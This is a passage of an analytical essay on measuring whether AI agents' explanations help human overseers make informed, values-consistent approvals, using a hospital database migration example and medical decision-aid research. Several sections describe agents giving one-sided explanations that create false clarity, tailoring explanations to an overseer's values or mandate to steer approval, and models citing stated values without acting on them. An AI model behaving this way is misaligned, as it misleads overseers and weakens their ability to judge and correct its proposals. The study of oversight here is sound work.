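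The evidence better supports testing the two abilities separately, because people who understood more of what the explanations contained were not significantly better at recognising what was missing. In the database example, an evaluator could ask whether the statement "someone has checked that the backup can restore the records" is true. The agent said only that a backup will run first, so the correct answer is "cannot tell". An overseer who answers "true" has assumed a check that may not have happened.

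### Understanding the decision and predicting the AI

Many researchers test explanations by whether they help people predict what a model will do, a property they call simulatability. Buçinca and colleagues' proxy task tested this by having people predict an AI's judgments about meals. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output, and predict what the model would do if the input were different.

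*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used counterfactual simulation, in which human participants and language models predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. The change in accuracy measures how much the explanation helped, and a drop means it misled them.

Recent results with language models as the predictors are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, for every model tested, the model's explanations of its own answers contained useful information for predicting its behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), the explanations of two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors. After further training, the Qwen models' explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because they contained confident, specific and often wrong claims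 about what would change the answer. The paper suggests that its result may differ from the more positive one because the tasks were different. The stronger predictors may also have been able to work out much from the transcript alone, so that trusting a false explanation reduced their accuracy more. If so, a test on novices would not show how the same explanation affects experts.

Predicting the agent's recommendations is a different skill from understanding the migration. An overseer who knows that the agent always recommends the fastest plan could correctly predict that it would still recommend migrating tonight if the risk were 10%, without knowing tonight's actual risk. Another overseer might know both percentages but be unable to predict what the agent would recommend in other circumstances.

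Understanding the decision matters more than simulatability when the overseer is approving or rejecting a single proposal. Simulatability matters when the overseer must decide how much freedom to give the agent, such as whether it may run migrations at smaller clinics without asking. Sometimes the overseer needs both. For example, if the agent will choose whether to restore the old system or carry on should the migration fail at 3 a.m., what it would do is part of tonight's plan, and the knowledge test should include a question about it.

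### Is recalling facts the same as understanding?

An overseer could memorise "2%" and "0.1%" and still not understand what they mean for the hospital. Sepucha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their test, which covers key facts but not "higher level comprehension".

Fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory of memory and decision making, distinguishes verbatim knowledge, which is memory of the exact words or numbers, from gist, which is their essential meaning. In the database case, the gist is that both plans will probably go well, that tonight's is clearly riskier, and that the safer one requires two weeks of double work from staff. An overseer might forget both percentages within an hour but remember the gist, or recite both percentages and still think the two plans are about equally safe. The table's tradeoff question tests gist, while its probability question mainly tests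 verbatim knowledge.

An overseer sometimes needs more than the gist. The choice between the plans depends on whether a lost day would be more than about 53 times as bad as the double work, and an overseer who knows only that tonight is riskier cannot make that comparison. Questions about gist can also contain a hidden judgment. "The risk tonight is tiny" and "tonight is twenty times as risky" are both fair summaries of the same figures, but they support different decisions. An evaluator can mark an overseer wrong for thinking the staged plan is riskier, but not for thinking 2% is acceptable.

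Transfer questions ask people to apply what they know to a case they have not seen. For example, an evaluator might ask how many of fifty hospitals should expect to lose a day's records if they all ran the same overnight migration (one), or whether halving the overnight risk would make the case for the staged plan stronger or weaker (weaker). Memorising the explanation would not be enough to answer these questions. However, people who are good with numbers will do better on them whatever they have read, so the evaluator needs a comparison group that did not see the explanation.

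Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, used a kind of transfer test to find out what people learn from incorrect explanations. They asked 160 Americans to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Everyone classified six buildings alone, then twelve more with or without help from an AI, then six new ones alone. There were four groups of 40, which differed only in the help they received. One group had no help, and the other three saw the AI's classifications, which were always right. Of those three, one saw only the classifications, one also read correct explanations, and one also read explanations that mentioned visible features of the building but gave reasons that belonged to a different style. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions.

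| Help with the twelve buildings | Correct during this stage | Correct alone afterwards | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's classification only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Classification and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Classification and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect and conclude that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone, but their evidence is weaker than that suggests. People who had read incorrect explanations did 9 points worse afterwards than those who had read correct ones, a difference that is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (corrected p = 0.085). The group given incorrect explanations did about as well as people who had seen only the classifications, and 12 points better than people who had received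 no help, presumably because seeing twelve correct classifications taught them something despite the incorrect explanations.

The descriptions are more worrying, because people who had read incorrect explanations described the styles significantly less well than those who had seen only the classifications (corrected p = 0.046), and no better than people who had received no help. An evaluator who looked only at the assisted stage would have seen 86% of answers correct, almost the same as with no explanation, and would have had little reason to suspect that the explanations were wrong.

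## How can one tell whether a decision fits the overseer's values?

An overseer who passes the knowledge test may still choose the plan that conflicts with what they care about. Medical researchers check for this with measures of values concordance. *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 systematic reviews and found no consensus on which measure to use. One of these reviews, from 2010, had counted 59 measures in 49 studies.

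Sepucha and Fowler compare three measures they have tried on patients. To see how each would work for the database migration, suppose an overseer rates four goals from 0 (not at all important) to 10 (extremely important): data safety 9, reversibility (being able to undo the migration) 7, speed 3 and staff time 4.

### Asking which option people wanted

The simplest way to measure fit is to ask people which option they wanted and check whether they got it. The choices on the knee questionnaire are surgery, non-surgical treatment and "I am not sure". Patients who are not sure count as mismatched, because Sepucha and Fowler think that clinicians should help patients reach a preference. In their surveys, about 25% of patients with arthritis or a herniated disc, and about 10% of those with breast cancer, had not received the treatment they said they wanted.

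Critics call this simple match a low bar, since it shows only that people who wanted an operation had one. Sepucha and Fowler still prefer it for judging hospitals' performance until researchers standardise something better. They were piloting a rule that patients could pass the checks before an operation only if they had stated a clear preference for it.

It is even easier for an overseer's choice to match their preference. A surgeon may operate on someone who wanted physiotherapy, but an overseer who wants the overnight migration can simply approve it. Their choice will match their preference even if they want the overnight plan only because they wrongly believe that the staged one is no safer. It is still worth asking overseers in private which plan they preferred, because the answer could reveal that an overseer preferred the staged plan but gave in to a manager.

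### Rating the drawbacks

The dissonance score is the average importance of the goals that count against the chosen option. The overnight plan is worse for data safety and reversibility, so with the ratings above, approving it gives a score of (9 + 7)/2 = 8. The staged plan is worse for speed and staff time, so approving it gives (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5. A lower score means a better fit, so the staged plan fits the overseer's values better.

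Sepucha and Fowler score only the option the patient received. Scoring both options would be safer, because someone who rates every goal 10 will score 10 whatever they choose. The patients often gave top ratings to goals such as relieving symptoms, and hardly anyone at a hospital would call data safety unimportant.

A more serious problem is that importance ratings ignore how much the options differ. The overnight plan would score 8 whether its risk of losing a day's records was 2% or one in a million. The ratings also don't show how bad a loss would be compared with the double work. An overseer who rates data safety 9 and staff time 4 might think a lost day is ten times as bad as two weeks of double work. The staged plan becomes the better choice only when a lost day is 53 times as bad, so if those are the only considerations, approving the overnight plan is right for this overseer despite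 its dissonance score of 8.

The list of goals may also leave out the decisive one, and the score gives every goal equal weight. Suppose a new ward opens tomorrow and can work only with the new system, and the overseer rates opening it on time 10. If the evaluator adds this goal to the list, the staged plan's score rises to (3 + 4 + 10)/3 = 5.7. That is still better than 8, even if the overseer thinks the opening outweighs everything else.

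### Predicting the choice from the goals

The concordance score avoids equal weights by estimating them from the choices of many people. Researchers use logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting a choice between two options. If *p* is the probability of choosing the staged plan, the model is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × safety + *b*₂ × reversibility + *b*₃ × speed + *b*₄ × staff time.

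The researchers find the values of *b* that best predict what people in the sample chose, then calculate *p* for each person. A person counts as a match if they chose the staged plan and *p* is above 0.5, or if they chose the overnight plan and *p* is below 0.5. The concordance score is the percentage of people who match.

Because the weights come from the whole sample, a person with unusual but sincere priorities counts as a mismatch. Sepucha and Fowler add that the method can compare only two options, requires more statistical skill, and is harder for patients and clinicians to understand.

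The regression also has a flaw that matters more for explanations: it takes people's actual choices as its standard, even if an explanation has misled them. Suppose there are two groups of 100 overseers, and half of each group rate data safety highly. One group reads a clear explanation, while the other reads that the backup makes both plans equally safe. The evaluator fits a separate regression to each group, using only whether people rated data safety highly.

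| Explanation | Rated safety highly: staged / overnight | Rated safety lower: staged / overnight | Concordance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 40 / 10 | 10 / 40 | 80% |
| Misleading | 5 / 45 | 5 / 45 | 90% |

With a single yes-or-no predictor, *p* is the share of similar people who chose the staged plan. Among misled overseers who care most about the records, *p* is 10%, so the 45 who approved the overnight plan all count as matches. The misleading explanation gets the higher score, although it led most of these overseers to take a risk they would probably have refused.

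An evaluator can prevent this by fitting the regression to people who understand the decision and applying it to everyone else. In this example, the regression fitted to overseers given the clear explanation predicts that people who rate safety highly will choose the staged plan. Among the misled overseers, only 5 of those who rated safety highly and 45 of those who rated it lower made the choice it predicts, so their concordance score falls from 90% to 50%.

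### Requiring knowledge as well

The Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, which Marteau and colleagues designed for decisions about medical screening and published in 2001, combines values with knowledge. As Sprosen and colleagues describe it, people answer eight factual questions and rate their attitude to having the test on four seven-point scales. A person makes an informed choice if they have good knowledge (a score above 4) and either have the test with a positive attitude to it (a score above 22 out of 28) or decline it with a negative one.

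The knowledge test should expose a misled overseer, whose approval agrees with their attitude but rests on a false belief, if the cut-off is high enough. Overseer A, who believed that the staged plan was no safer, scored 60%. If the evaluator accepted any score above half, as Marteau and colleagues did, A would count as knowledgeable, and A's enthusiastic approval of the overnight plan would be classed as an informed choice.

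Researchers set these cut-offs in different ways. In *Personalised informed choice on evidence and controversy on mammography screening*, adequate knowledge means at least 8 correct answers out of 13. The multiple sclerosis trial in *Evaluator-blinded trial evaluating nurse-led immunotherapy DEcision Coaching* used the score that the best 30% of patients reached at the start, so its standard depended on how much the trial's patients already knew. *Effectiveness of a decision aid for colorectal cancer screening* does not combine the parts into a single measure, because its researchers doubted that any cut-off could be more than arbitrary. Reporting knowledge and agreement with values separately seems wiser for overseers too, since failing a combined measure doesn't show whether to correct the overseer's facts or ask why they chose against their own priorities.

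The measure also doesn't assess how people reach their choice. An overseer who approves every proposal out of habit could pass if they knew the facts and liked the plan. *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, a study of pregnant women in the Netherlands, used a version that adds deliberation as a fourth requirement.

Some researchers have changed the measure so much that it no longer compares values with choices. Sepucha and colleagues found 13 decision-aid trials that reported whether choices fitted values, and six of them used some form of this measure. In some versions, patients passed if they knew enough, said they felt clear about their values and could name the treatment they wanted, but nobody checked whether that treatment suited their goals. Sepucha and colleagues warn that an apparent rise in values-based choices may therefore show only that decision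 aids raise knowledge and make people feel less conflicted. An informed overseer who is clear that data safety comes first, but also clear that they want the riskier plan, would pass such a test.

### Asking about the tradeoff directly

For the choice between the two migration plans, an evaluator could ask the overseer how large the extra risk of losing a day's records must be to justify two weeks of double work to avoid it. An overseer who answers 1% considers a lost day 100 times as bad as the double work. The overnight plan adds 1.9 percentage points of risk, so this overseer should choose the staged plan. An overseer who answers 5% considers a lost day only 20 times as bad and should choose the overnight plan.

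The answer takes account of the size of the risk, unlike a dissonance score, and doesn't depend on other overseers' choices, unlike a regression. But people may struggle to give a number, and this question leaves out reversibility. An overseer's answer might also depend on whether the evaluator describes the risk as 1% or as one hospital in a hundred.

Medical researchers have tested exercises, such as worksheets and interactive websites, that help people work out what matters to them. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviewed randomised trials of these exercises. Compared with no exercise, or with encouraging people to think about their values, the exercises reduced the share of choices that conflicted with people's values by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6). The most effective kind was multicriteria decision analysis, in which people rate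 how much each outcome matters and a model calculates how well each option fits those ratings. This result may be partly circular, because a method that shows people which option fits their ratings is likely to do well when researchers also use ratings to judge the choice.

Feeling clear about one's values does not replace this comparison. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) found in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* that an exercise of this kind improved the match between people's values and choices, but did not make them feel clearer about their values.

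### Whose values count?

A patient who chooses surgery lives with the result, but an overseer mostly decides for others. In the database case, the nurses do the double work, and the patients bear much of the risk if medication records disappear. An overseer who cares little about either group could approve the overnight plan and still match their own ratings perfectly. The measures above would then show that the decision fits the overseer's values, but not that it is a good decision.

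The overseer may also gain personally from one option. In an experiment described in an article from Harvard, participants acted as loan officers and allocated a real $10,000 loan to one of two unemployed borrowers. An AI rated one borrower low risk and the other high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see these ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could. Some participants' bonuses depended on repayment, as the lender's profit would, and these participants were more likely to look at the ratings. A participant who cared only about the bonus and picked the low-risk borrower would score perfectly on values concordance, even if the choice was unfair to the other borrower.

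Research on patients offers limited help here, because most of it assumes that people choose for themselves. Sprosen and colleagues, for example, excluded reviews of decisions made by a proxy. The closest parallel is care for people with advanced dementia, whose relatives often decide for them. Some of the trials in *Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care* counted a decision as concordant when the relative and the staff named the same main goal, such as comfort. In one of these trials, agreement did not differ from the control group's after three months, but it did by nine months or the resident's death.

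Two people who decide on someone's behalf can agree and both be wrong about what that person wants. Another study in the review included the residents, using personalised videos of their care preferences, and reported more agreement between residents, relatives and staff. For the migration, this would mean asking nurses and patients which trade-offs they would accept, instead of checking whether the overseer agrees with the IT director.

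The people affected will not all give the same answer. Nurses might accept almost any amount of double work to protect medication records, while the billing office might want the new system tonight. Witteman and colleagues note that guidance on measuring preferences is often written for decisions about whole groups, such as whether to approve a drug, which makes it less useful to individual patients. It may suit overseers better, since their decisions also affect groups.

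A hospital could settle these disagreements in advance with a written mandate. It might require staff to accept two weeks of double work to avoid an extra risk of 1% or more of losing a day's records, and forbid irreversible changes without a tested backup. An evaluator could then judge a single decision without asking the overseer to rate anything. The overnight plan exceeds the 1% limit, so approving it would breach the mandate unless the overseer recorded a good reason for an exception.

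This proposal is untested, and a mandate has weaknesses. It reflects the values of whoever wrote it, and they may not have consulted the wards. It can't anticipate every case, so it should also include instructions for overseers when the risk is unknown, as it is for the hospital's oldest records. But it gives the overseer a standard that the agent's explanation cannot change.

### When an explanation changes the values

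Personal ratings have no such protection. Suppose the agent's explanation focuses on tired nurses and the relief of finishing tonight. After reading it, an overseer who had given the original ratings might rate data safety 6, reversibility 5, speed 7 and staff time 8. Approving the overnight plan would now have a dissonance score of (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5, compared with (7 + 8)/2 = 7.5 for the staged plan. The same choice has gone from a bad fit to a good one because the explanation changed the ratings that the evaluator uses to judge it.

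The evaluator should therefore record the overseer's values both before and after the explanation appears. Medical researchers often can't do this. Sepucha and Fowler say that asking about preferences around the time of the decision would be ideal, but that surveying patients after an operation is more practical because hospital records show who had one. They admit that by then patients may have changed their preferences or forgotten them. The method also misses everyone who decided against the operation. An approval system for AI proposals could easily ask every overseer before showing them the explanation, including those who later reject the proposal.

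However, not every change in values is a distortion. In *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) argue that people depend on others to understand and apply their own values, and that language models could help patients "give precision" to abstract values by discussing how each treatment would affect what they care about. Similarly, an overseer might rate staff time 4 because they imagine some extra typing. If they learn that running two systems could lead nurses to enter a dose in the wrong one, they may reasonably raise the rating to 8. The decision should then be judged by the second rating, because the overseer gave it more thought.

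This is a strong objection to treating a person's first ratings as their true values, since few people have considered how they feel about reversibility before being asked. The same three writers also warn that language models might end up "subtly steering patients toward certain value hierarchies" (quoted in Basu, 2026, *The Value Sensitivity Gap*).

An experiment could help show whether an explanation prompted overseers to reflect on their values or steered them toward a plan. The evaluator would give every overseer the same facts, then randomly assign half to read an explanation recommending the overnight plan and half to read one recommending the staged plan. If learning about nurses' workload changes people's values, ratings of staff time should rise in both groups. If they rise only among people who read the argument for the overnight plan, the advocacy is probably responsible. The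 evaluator could then show each group the other explanation and see whether the ratings move back.

### Explanations that borrow the overseer's criteria

An explanation can also present the recommendation as if it followed from a person's values, without changing those values. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tested this with 167 participants and three prediction tasks: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether someone would want a second date, and whether a defendant would reoffend within two years.

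Participants first made some decisions without help, so that the researchers could estimate which criteria each person relied on. They then made 50 more, each time giving their own answer, seeing the AI's prediction and explanation, and giving a final answer. The researchers never altered the predictions. They altered only the explanations, by mixing the criteria the AI had used with those the participant seemed to use:

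criteria shown = (1 − α) × AI's criteria + α × participant's criteria.

The explanation reflected the AI's criteria when α was 0 and the participant's own criteria, presented as the AI's, when α was 1. Participants saw ten explanations at each of five levels of α and did not know about the adjustment.

In the income and dating tasks, people agreed with the AI significantly more often when α was 0.75 or higher than when it was 0. In the dating task, agreement was also higher at 0.25. In the reoffending task, agreement did not change significantly, but trust and satisfaction rose. Yang and colleagues also found that the adjustment made participants more uniformly susceptible to influence.

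More agreement does not necessarily mean worse decisions, because the AI may have been right when the participant was wrong. But the adjusted explanations gave people no better reason to agree, because they described the same prediction less accurately. An overseer who says that a decision reflected their priorities may only be recognising those priorities in the explanation. In the database case, an agent that knew the overseer's ratings could open its explanation with the backup and barely mention speed, while recommending the same overnight plan with the same 2% risk. If the agent could read the written mandate, it could tailor its explanation to that in a similar way.

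For the reoffending task, 71.8% of participants objected to the adjustment when the researchers revealed it, 95.2% said disclosure was necessary, and 64.7% said disclosure should be mandatory. Participants were more accepting of the adjustment in the dating task, but still expected to be told about it.

Basu examined the opposite problem, in which an AI is told a person's values and mentions them but may not use them. Basu gave four language models (GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) two medical cases, one about cancer and one about the heart. Each model received each case 13 times, once with no stated preference and 12 times with one, such as quality of life over length of life. In each of the 104 trials, the model recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

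All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time the patient stated any. Yet the average change in treatment aggressiveness was only about 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible change. When a preference clearly called for more or less aggressive treatment, DeepSeek-R1 always shifted in that direction, while Gemini 3 Pro did so 62.5% of the time. When the patient stated no preferences, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. Telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before reasoning did not make it more responsive to them.

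This was a small pilot with one run per condition, and newer models may behave differently. The models produced the aggressiveness scores themselves, and no clinician checked them. A small change is not always a mistake, because a patient's preference may be too weak to change which treatment is best. Still, Basu's results show that a sentence such as "I have taken your concern for data safety into account" is poor evidence that the recommendation depends on that concern.

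The database example allows a stricter test, because we can calculate when the recommendation should change. An evaluator could tell the agent that the hospital considers a lost day 10, 40, 100 or 500 times as bad as the double work, and ask for a recommendation each time. If nothing else matters, the agent should recommend the overnight plan at 10 and 40 and the staged plan at 100 and 500. If it recommends the overnight plan every time, the hospital's values are not affecting the recommendation, even if the agent often cites them in its explanation.

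## What does a decisional-conflict score show?

Medical researchers use the term "decisional conflict" for a feeling of uncertainty about which course of action to take. An overseer who knows the facts and chooses in line with the hospital's values can still feel it, while one who has learned almost nothing can feel no doubt. It is more likely when the stakes are high, when the outcomes are uncertain, or when every option means giving up something the person values.

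The usual measure is the Decisional Conflict Scale, described in O'Connor's *User Manual* (1993). People first say which option they prefer, or that they are unsure. They then respond to 16 statements in five subscales.

| Subscale | Items | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 3 | "I know the benefits of each option." |
| Values clarity | 3 | "I am clear about which benefits matter most to me." |
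| Support | 3 | "I am choosing without pressure from others." |
| Uncertainty | 3 | "I feel sure about what to choose." |
| Effective decision | 4 | "I expect to stick with my decision." |

Each answer scores from 0 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree), and

score = (sum of the 16 items / 16) × 25.

The score runs from 0 (no conflict) to 100 (extreme conflict). Each subscale has its own score, the average of its items times 25. Someone who agrees with every statement, but never strongly, scores 25. O'Connor reports that people who score below 25 tend to carry out their decisions, while those who score above 37.5 tend to delay or feel unsure about going ahead.

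Clinics can use a shorter version called SURE, which has four yes-or-no questions. Patients say whether they feel sure about the best choice, know the benefits and risks, are clear about which of these matter most to them, and have enough support and advice. Each "yes" scores one point, and a total of 3 or less indicates decisional conflict.

Every item on both versions measures a feeling. Even agreeing with "I know the benefits of each option" shows only that the person thinks they know them. Of 292 patients with knee arthritis who answered the SURE questions, 98% said they knew the benefits and risks of each option. A different group of patients averaged 61% on the arthritis knowledge test described earlier.

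### False clarity

People score best on the uncertainty subscale when they are clear about the best choice, feel sure and find the decision easy. If two treatments are about equally good for a patient, a decision aid that accurately reports this may leave the patient unsure. It will then score worse than an aid that makes one treatment look obviously better. The second aid produces false clarity, a feeling that one option is clearly best when, on the evidence, the choice is close or uncertain.

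Nelson, Han and colleagues (2007), in *Rethinking the objectives of decision aids*, called the goal of reducing decisional conflict "conceptually untenable" and proposed dropping it. Vickers took up their argument in *Decisional Conflict, Regret, and the Burden of Rational Decision Making* (2017), including the point that thinking carefully about outcomes and goals may increase people's conflict. Janis and Mann, the psychologists who first described decisional conflict, thought that people make mistakes because they want quick relief from the stress of a difficult decision. An explanation that provides this relief could encourage the same mistakes.

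Kaltoft, Nielsen and Dowie (2018), in *The Evaluation of Decision Support Tools Requires a Measure of Decision Quality*, examined how the three uncertainty items affect trial results. Of the 105 trials in the 2017 Cochrane review of decision aids, 63 used the Decisional Conflict Scale. Kaltoft and colleagues analysed the 20 that reported all five subscales and contributed to the pooled result. Uncertainty was the worst of the five scores in 18 of the 20 groups that used a decision aid and in 12 of the 20 that had usual care. On average, it was 46% higher than the mean of the other four scores with an aid and 22% higher without one. In five trials, people were less sure with the aid than without it, and in three of those five they also felt better informed.

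If uncertainty is the highest score after people use a decision aid, that is limited evidence that the aid did harm, because uncertainty can also be the highest score before anyone sees one. At the start of a trial, 473 men with prostate cancer averaged 52 for uncertainty and between 30 and 38 for feeling uninformed, unclear about their values and unsupported (Pozzar, Berry and Hong, 2019, *Item response theory analysis and properties of decisional conflict scales*).

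The effect on the total score is also modest. Suppose the other four subscales average 30 under usual care and 21 with an aid, and the uncertainty score exceeds that average by the percentages Kaltoft and colleagues found. The aid then lowers the total by 8.4 points, or by 9 points if the evaluator leaves uncertainty out.

The five trials in which people became less sure are more relevant, but they would support the objection only if the choices were close. Kaltoft and colleagues say only that they may have been. They add that their objection doesn't depend on these figures, because if two options are equally good, it is correct to feel unsure which is better, however rarely this happens in trials.

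The more recent *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults* compared 51 patients who received ordinary counselling with 23 who also used a decision aid. Average conflict scores fell to about 10 in both groups. After statistical adjustment, the aid made no difference to the total score, but patients who used it scored 6.5 points worse on uncertainty (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 11.2). Before adjustment, they scored better on uncertainty than the other group, though the difference was not significant. Even if the adjusted result is right, it could mean that the aid confused patients or that it showed them how close the choice was.

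False clarity is a bigger problem for SURE, where feeling sure accounts for a quarter of the score instead of three sixteenths. A patient who is well informed, clear about their values and well supported, but who correctly sees the options as evenly balanced, scores 3 out of 4, which counts as decisional conflict under the rule above.

### In defence of the scale

Misra-Hebert and Kattan (2017) replied to Vickers that conflict is a normal part of rational decisions but "should be a temporary state" that ends in certainty about the final choice. This is partly right, since a patient cannot deliberate forever and an overseer may have to decide by tonight. But people can settle on an option without being certain that it is the best one. An overseer might approve the overnight plan, expect to stick with it, and still think the staged plan was almost as good. The evaluator can use the effective-decision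 subscale to measure whether people expect to stick with their decision, without rewarding certainty.

Another defence is that the scale predicts behaviour. O'Connor cites an unpublished master's thesis that pooled earlier studies. For each one-unit rise in the score, people were 59 times more likely to change their minds, 23 times more likely to delay the decision, 5 times more likely to express regret and 3 times more likely to fail a knowledge test. (A unit is presumably one point on the older 1-to-5 scoring, which equals 25 points out of 100.)

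The relation with knowledge is the weakest of the four. Delay is also not always bad, since an overseer who postpones the migration to ask whether anyone has tested the backup is doing the job well.

More importantly, these figures are comparisons between people, whereas the evaluator wants to compare explanations. Among overseers who read the same balanced explanation, those who understood it least may well feel the most conflict. But a one-sided explanation can lower both conflict and understanding, so a drop in conflict doesn't show that an explanation improved understanding.

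Some researchers accept the criticism and use the scale anyway. *Impact of a web-based treatment decision aid for early-stage prostate cancer*, a trial protocol, makes decisional conflict its primary measure. It acknowledges that a high score might reflect the effort of absorbing all the information and realising how difficult the decision is, and it includes other measures to help interpret the result.

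One could also keep only the less controversial subscales. In *Measures of Decision Aid Quality Are Preference-Sensitive and Interest-Conflicted*, Dowie, Kaltoft and Rajput quote the IPDAS collaboration's guidance on measuring the quality of the decision-making process. The guidance suggests using the informed and values-clarity subscales to find out whether patients feel informed and clear about what matters to them.

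Dowie and colleagues would also exclude knowledge tests, partly because whoever writes the questions decides which facts count. They prefer to let people weight the criteria themselves, and Kaltoft and colleagues recommend an instrument that does this, MyDecisionQuality, which members of the same group developed. They acknowledge that their own preferences shape this view. A patient arguably has the right to decide that some fact about an operation doesn't matter, but an overseer acting for a whole hospital has a weaker claim to ignore the risk to its records.

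### Does regret reveal a bad decision?

Since conflict predicts regret, an evaluator might prefer to measure regret directly. The Decision Regret Scale has five statements, including that the decision was right and that the person would make the same choice again. Scores run from 0 to 100, and *Suboptimal quality of female oncofertility care* treats 1 to 25 as mild regret and anything higher as moderate to severe. Most patients have little regret. *Extent and Predictors of Decision Regret about Health Care Decisions*, a systematic review of 59 studies, found an average score of 16.5 and lists higher decisional conflict among the most often reported risk factors.

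Part of this relation between conflict and regret may come from how researchers measure it. In *Latent Profiles of Decision Regret and Associated Factors*, patients completed both scales after doctors had fitted a device for delivering cancer drugs. Someone who already regretted the choice would be unlikely to report satisfaction with it, so the two scales overlapped. The study recommends measuring conflict before the decision and regret later. Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem in *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* by measuring regret two weeks after the consultation. They still found the relation among 258 Canadian patients.

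But *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making* explains that regret has two sources. People may blame themselves for deciding badly, or learn that another choice would have turned out better. Relying on the second kind of regret has the same problem as judging decisions by their outcomes, because most overseers who approve the overnight migration without knowing its risk will never have a reason to regret it.

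Measuring regret may even make the cautious choice look worse. Overseers who choose the staged plan all face two weeks of complaints about double work, and almost none of them will ever know whether the plan prevented a loss. They could easily report more regret than the overseers who took the risk.

Shaffer and Hulsey (2009), in *Are patient decision aids effective?*, divide measures of good judgment into those that compare a judgment with facts and those that check whether it is consistent with the person's own values. Decisional conflict and regret fit neither group, and Shaffer and Hulsey consider them indicators of good judgment at best.

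### Comparing two explanations

The scale could mislead an evaluator. Suppose two groups of overseers read different explanations of the overnight migration. One group reads the agent's original, one-sided explanation. The other reads a balanced one that gives both percentages, describes the double work and includes the fact that the failure rate for the oldest records is unknown. The table shows invented results for a typical reader in each group.

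| Measure | One-sided explanation | Balanced explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Informed (sum of items) | 1 | 2 |
| Values clarity | 1 | 3 |
| Support | 1 | 3 |
| Uncertainty | 0 | 9 |
| Effective decision | 1 | 5 |
| **Sum of all 16 items** | **4** | **22** |
| **Decisional conflict (0–100)** | **6.25** | **34.4** |
| **Knowledge test** | **40%** | **80%** |

An evaluator who used only the scale would choose the one-sided explanation, because its readers scored 28 points lower. Their score is far below 25, in the range where people tend to go ahead with a decision, even though they got three of the five factual questions wrong. Readers of the balanced explanation got four right, but their score is close to the mark at which people start to delay.

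Removing the uncertainty items wouldn't solve the problem. With the remaining 13 items, the scores would be 7.7 and 25.0, so the one-sided explanation would still score 17 points better. Its readers feel better informed because they don't know that anything is missing. The evaluator needs the knowledge test to discover that they lack information.

The evaluator also needs to know how close the choice was. Suppose the hospital considers a lost day 50 times as bad as two weeks of double work, just short of the 53 or so at which the staged plan becomes better. The two plans are then almost equally good, and the unknown failure rate for old records could easily change which one is better, so a well-informed overseer should feel unsure.

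If the hospital considers a lost day 500 times as bad, the staged plan is clearly better. An overseer who knows both percentages but still feels torn may not have combined them with the hospital's values. In that case, the same score of 34.4 would be a reason to improve the explanation.

The next table suggests how to read the uncertainty subscale alongside the other two pieces of information.

| Overseer's knowledge and the choice | Feels sure | Feels unsure |
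|---|---|---|
| Knows the facts, one plan clearly better | Appropriate | May not have combined the facts, or may be considering something the evaluator left out |
| Knows the facts, plans nearly equal | May have overlooked a tradeoff | Appropriate |
| Gets essential facts wrong | Likely to act on the error without asking | May ask for help before acting |

An evaluator could test an explanation by telling some overseers that the hospital's ratio is 10, others that it is 50, and others that it is 500. After a good explanation, uncertainty should be high at 50 and low at 10 and 500. If it is low at all three, the explanation is probably producing false clarity. This is only a suggested test, and it works for the migration because the threshold is easy to calculate. For many real proposals, the evaluator would have to ask well-informed people who know the hospital's priorities how close they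 think the choice is.

### Using the scale with overseers

The five subscales could help diagnose different problems, so an evaluator should report them separately. The informed subscale is most useful alongside the knowledge test, because overseers who score well on it but answer the test incorrectly don't know what they are missing. A worse score may mean that an overseer has just discovered a gap in their knowledge. In *PreCare* (2025), a study of an AI-assisted website for planning future medical care, one participant preferred the version without AI assistants. The assistants had "made me realize that I didn't fully understand my options", which lowered the participant's confidence. *PreCare* treats this as a frustration that a more empathetic assistant should ease, but the realization may have been valuable.

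The values-clarity items refer to what matters "to me". They would need new wording, since an overseer should also be clear about what matters to nurses and patients. This subscale could show that the hospital has given its overseers no guidance on how to weigh lost records against staff time.

The support subscale covers advice and pressure, but it might not reveal that a manager is pushing for approval. Pozzar and colleagues found that the item about pressure was the worst at distinguishing patients with more conflict from those with less. Even very conflicted patients usually said they had enough support and were choosing freely. An overseer's reassuring answer would be even weaker evidence if their manager might see it.

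High uncertainty could show that an overseer needs more time or advice, that the choice is close, or that an explanation made the overseer think. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians who received AI recommendations with explanations rated the cases as more difficult. The researchers suggest that the explanations prompted the clinicians to consider more factors, especially when the recommendation went against their own judgment. Those clinicians would probably have scored worse on the item "This decision is easy for me to make".

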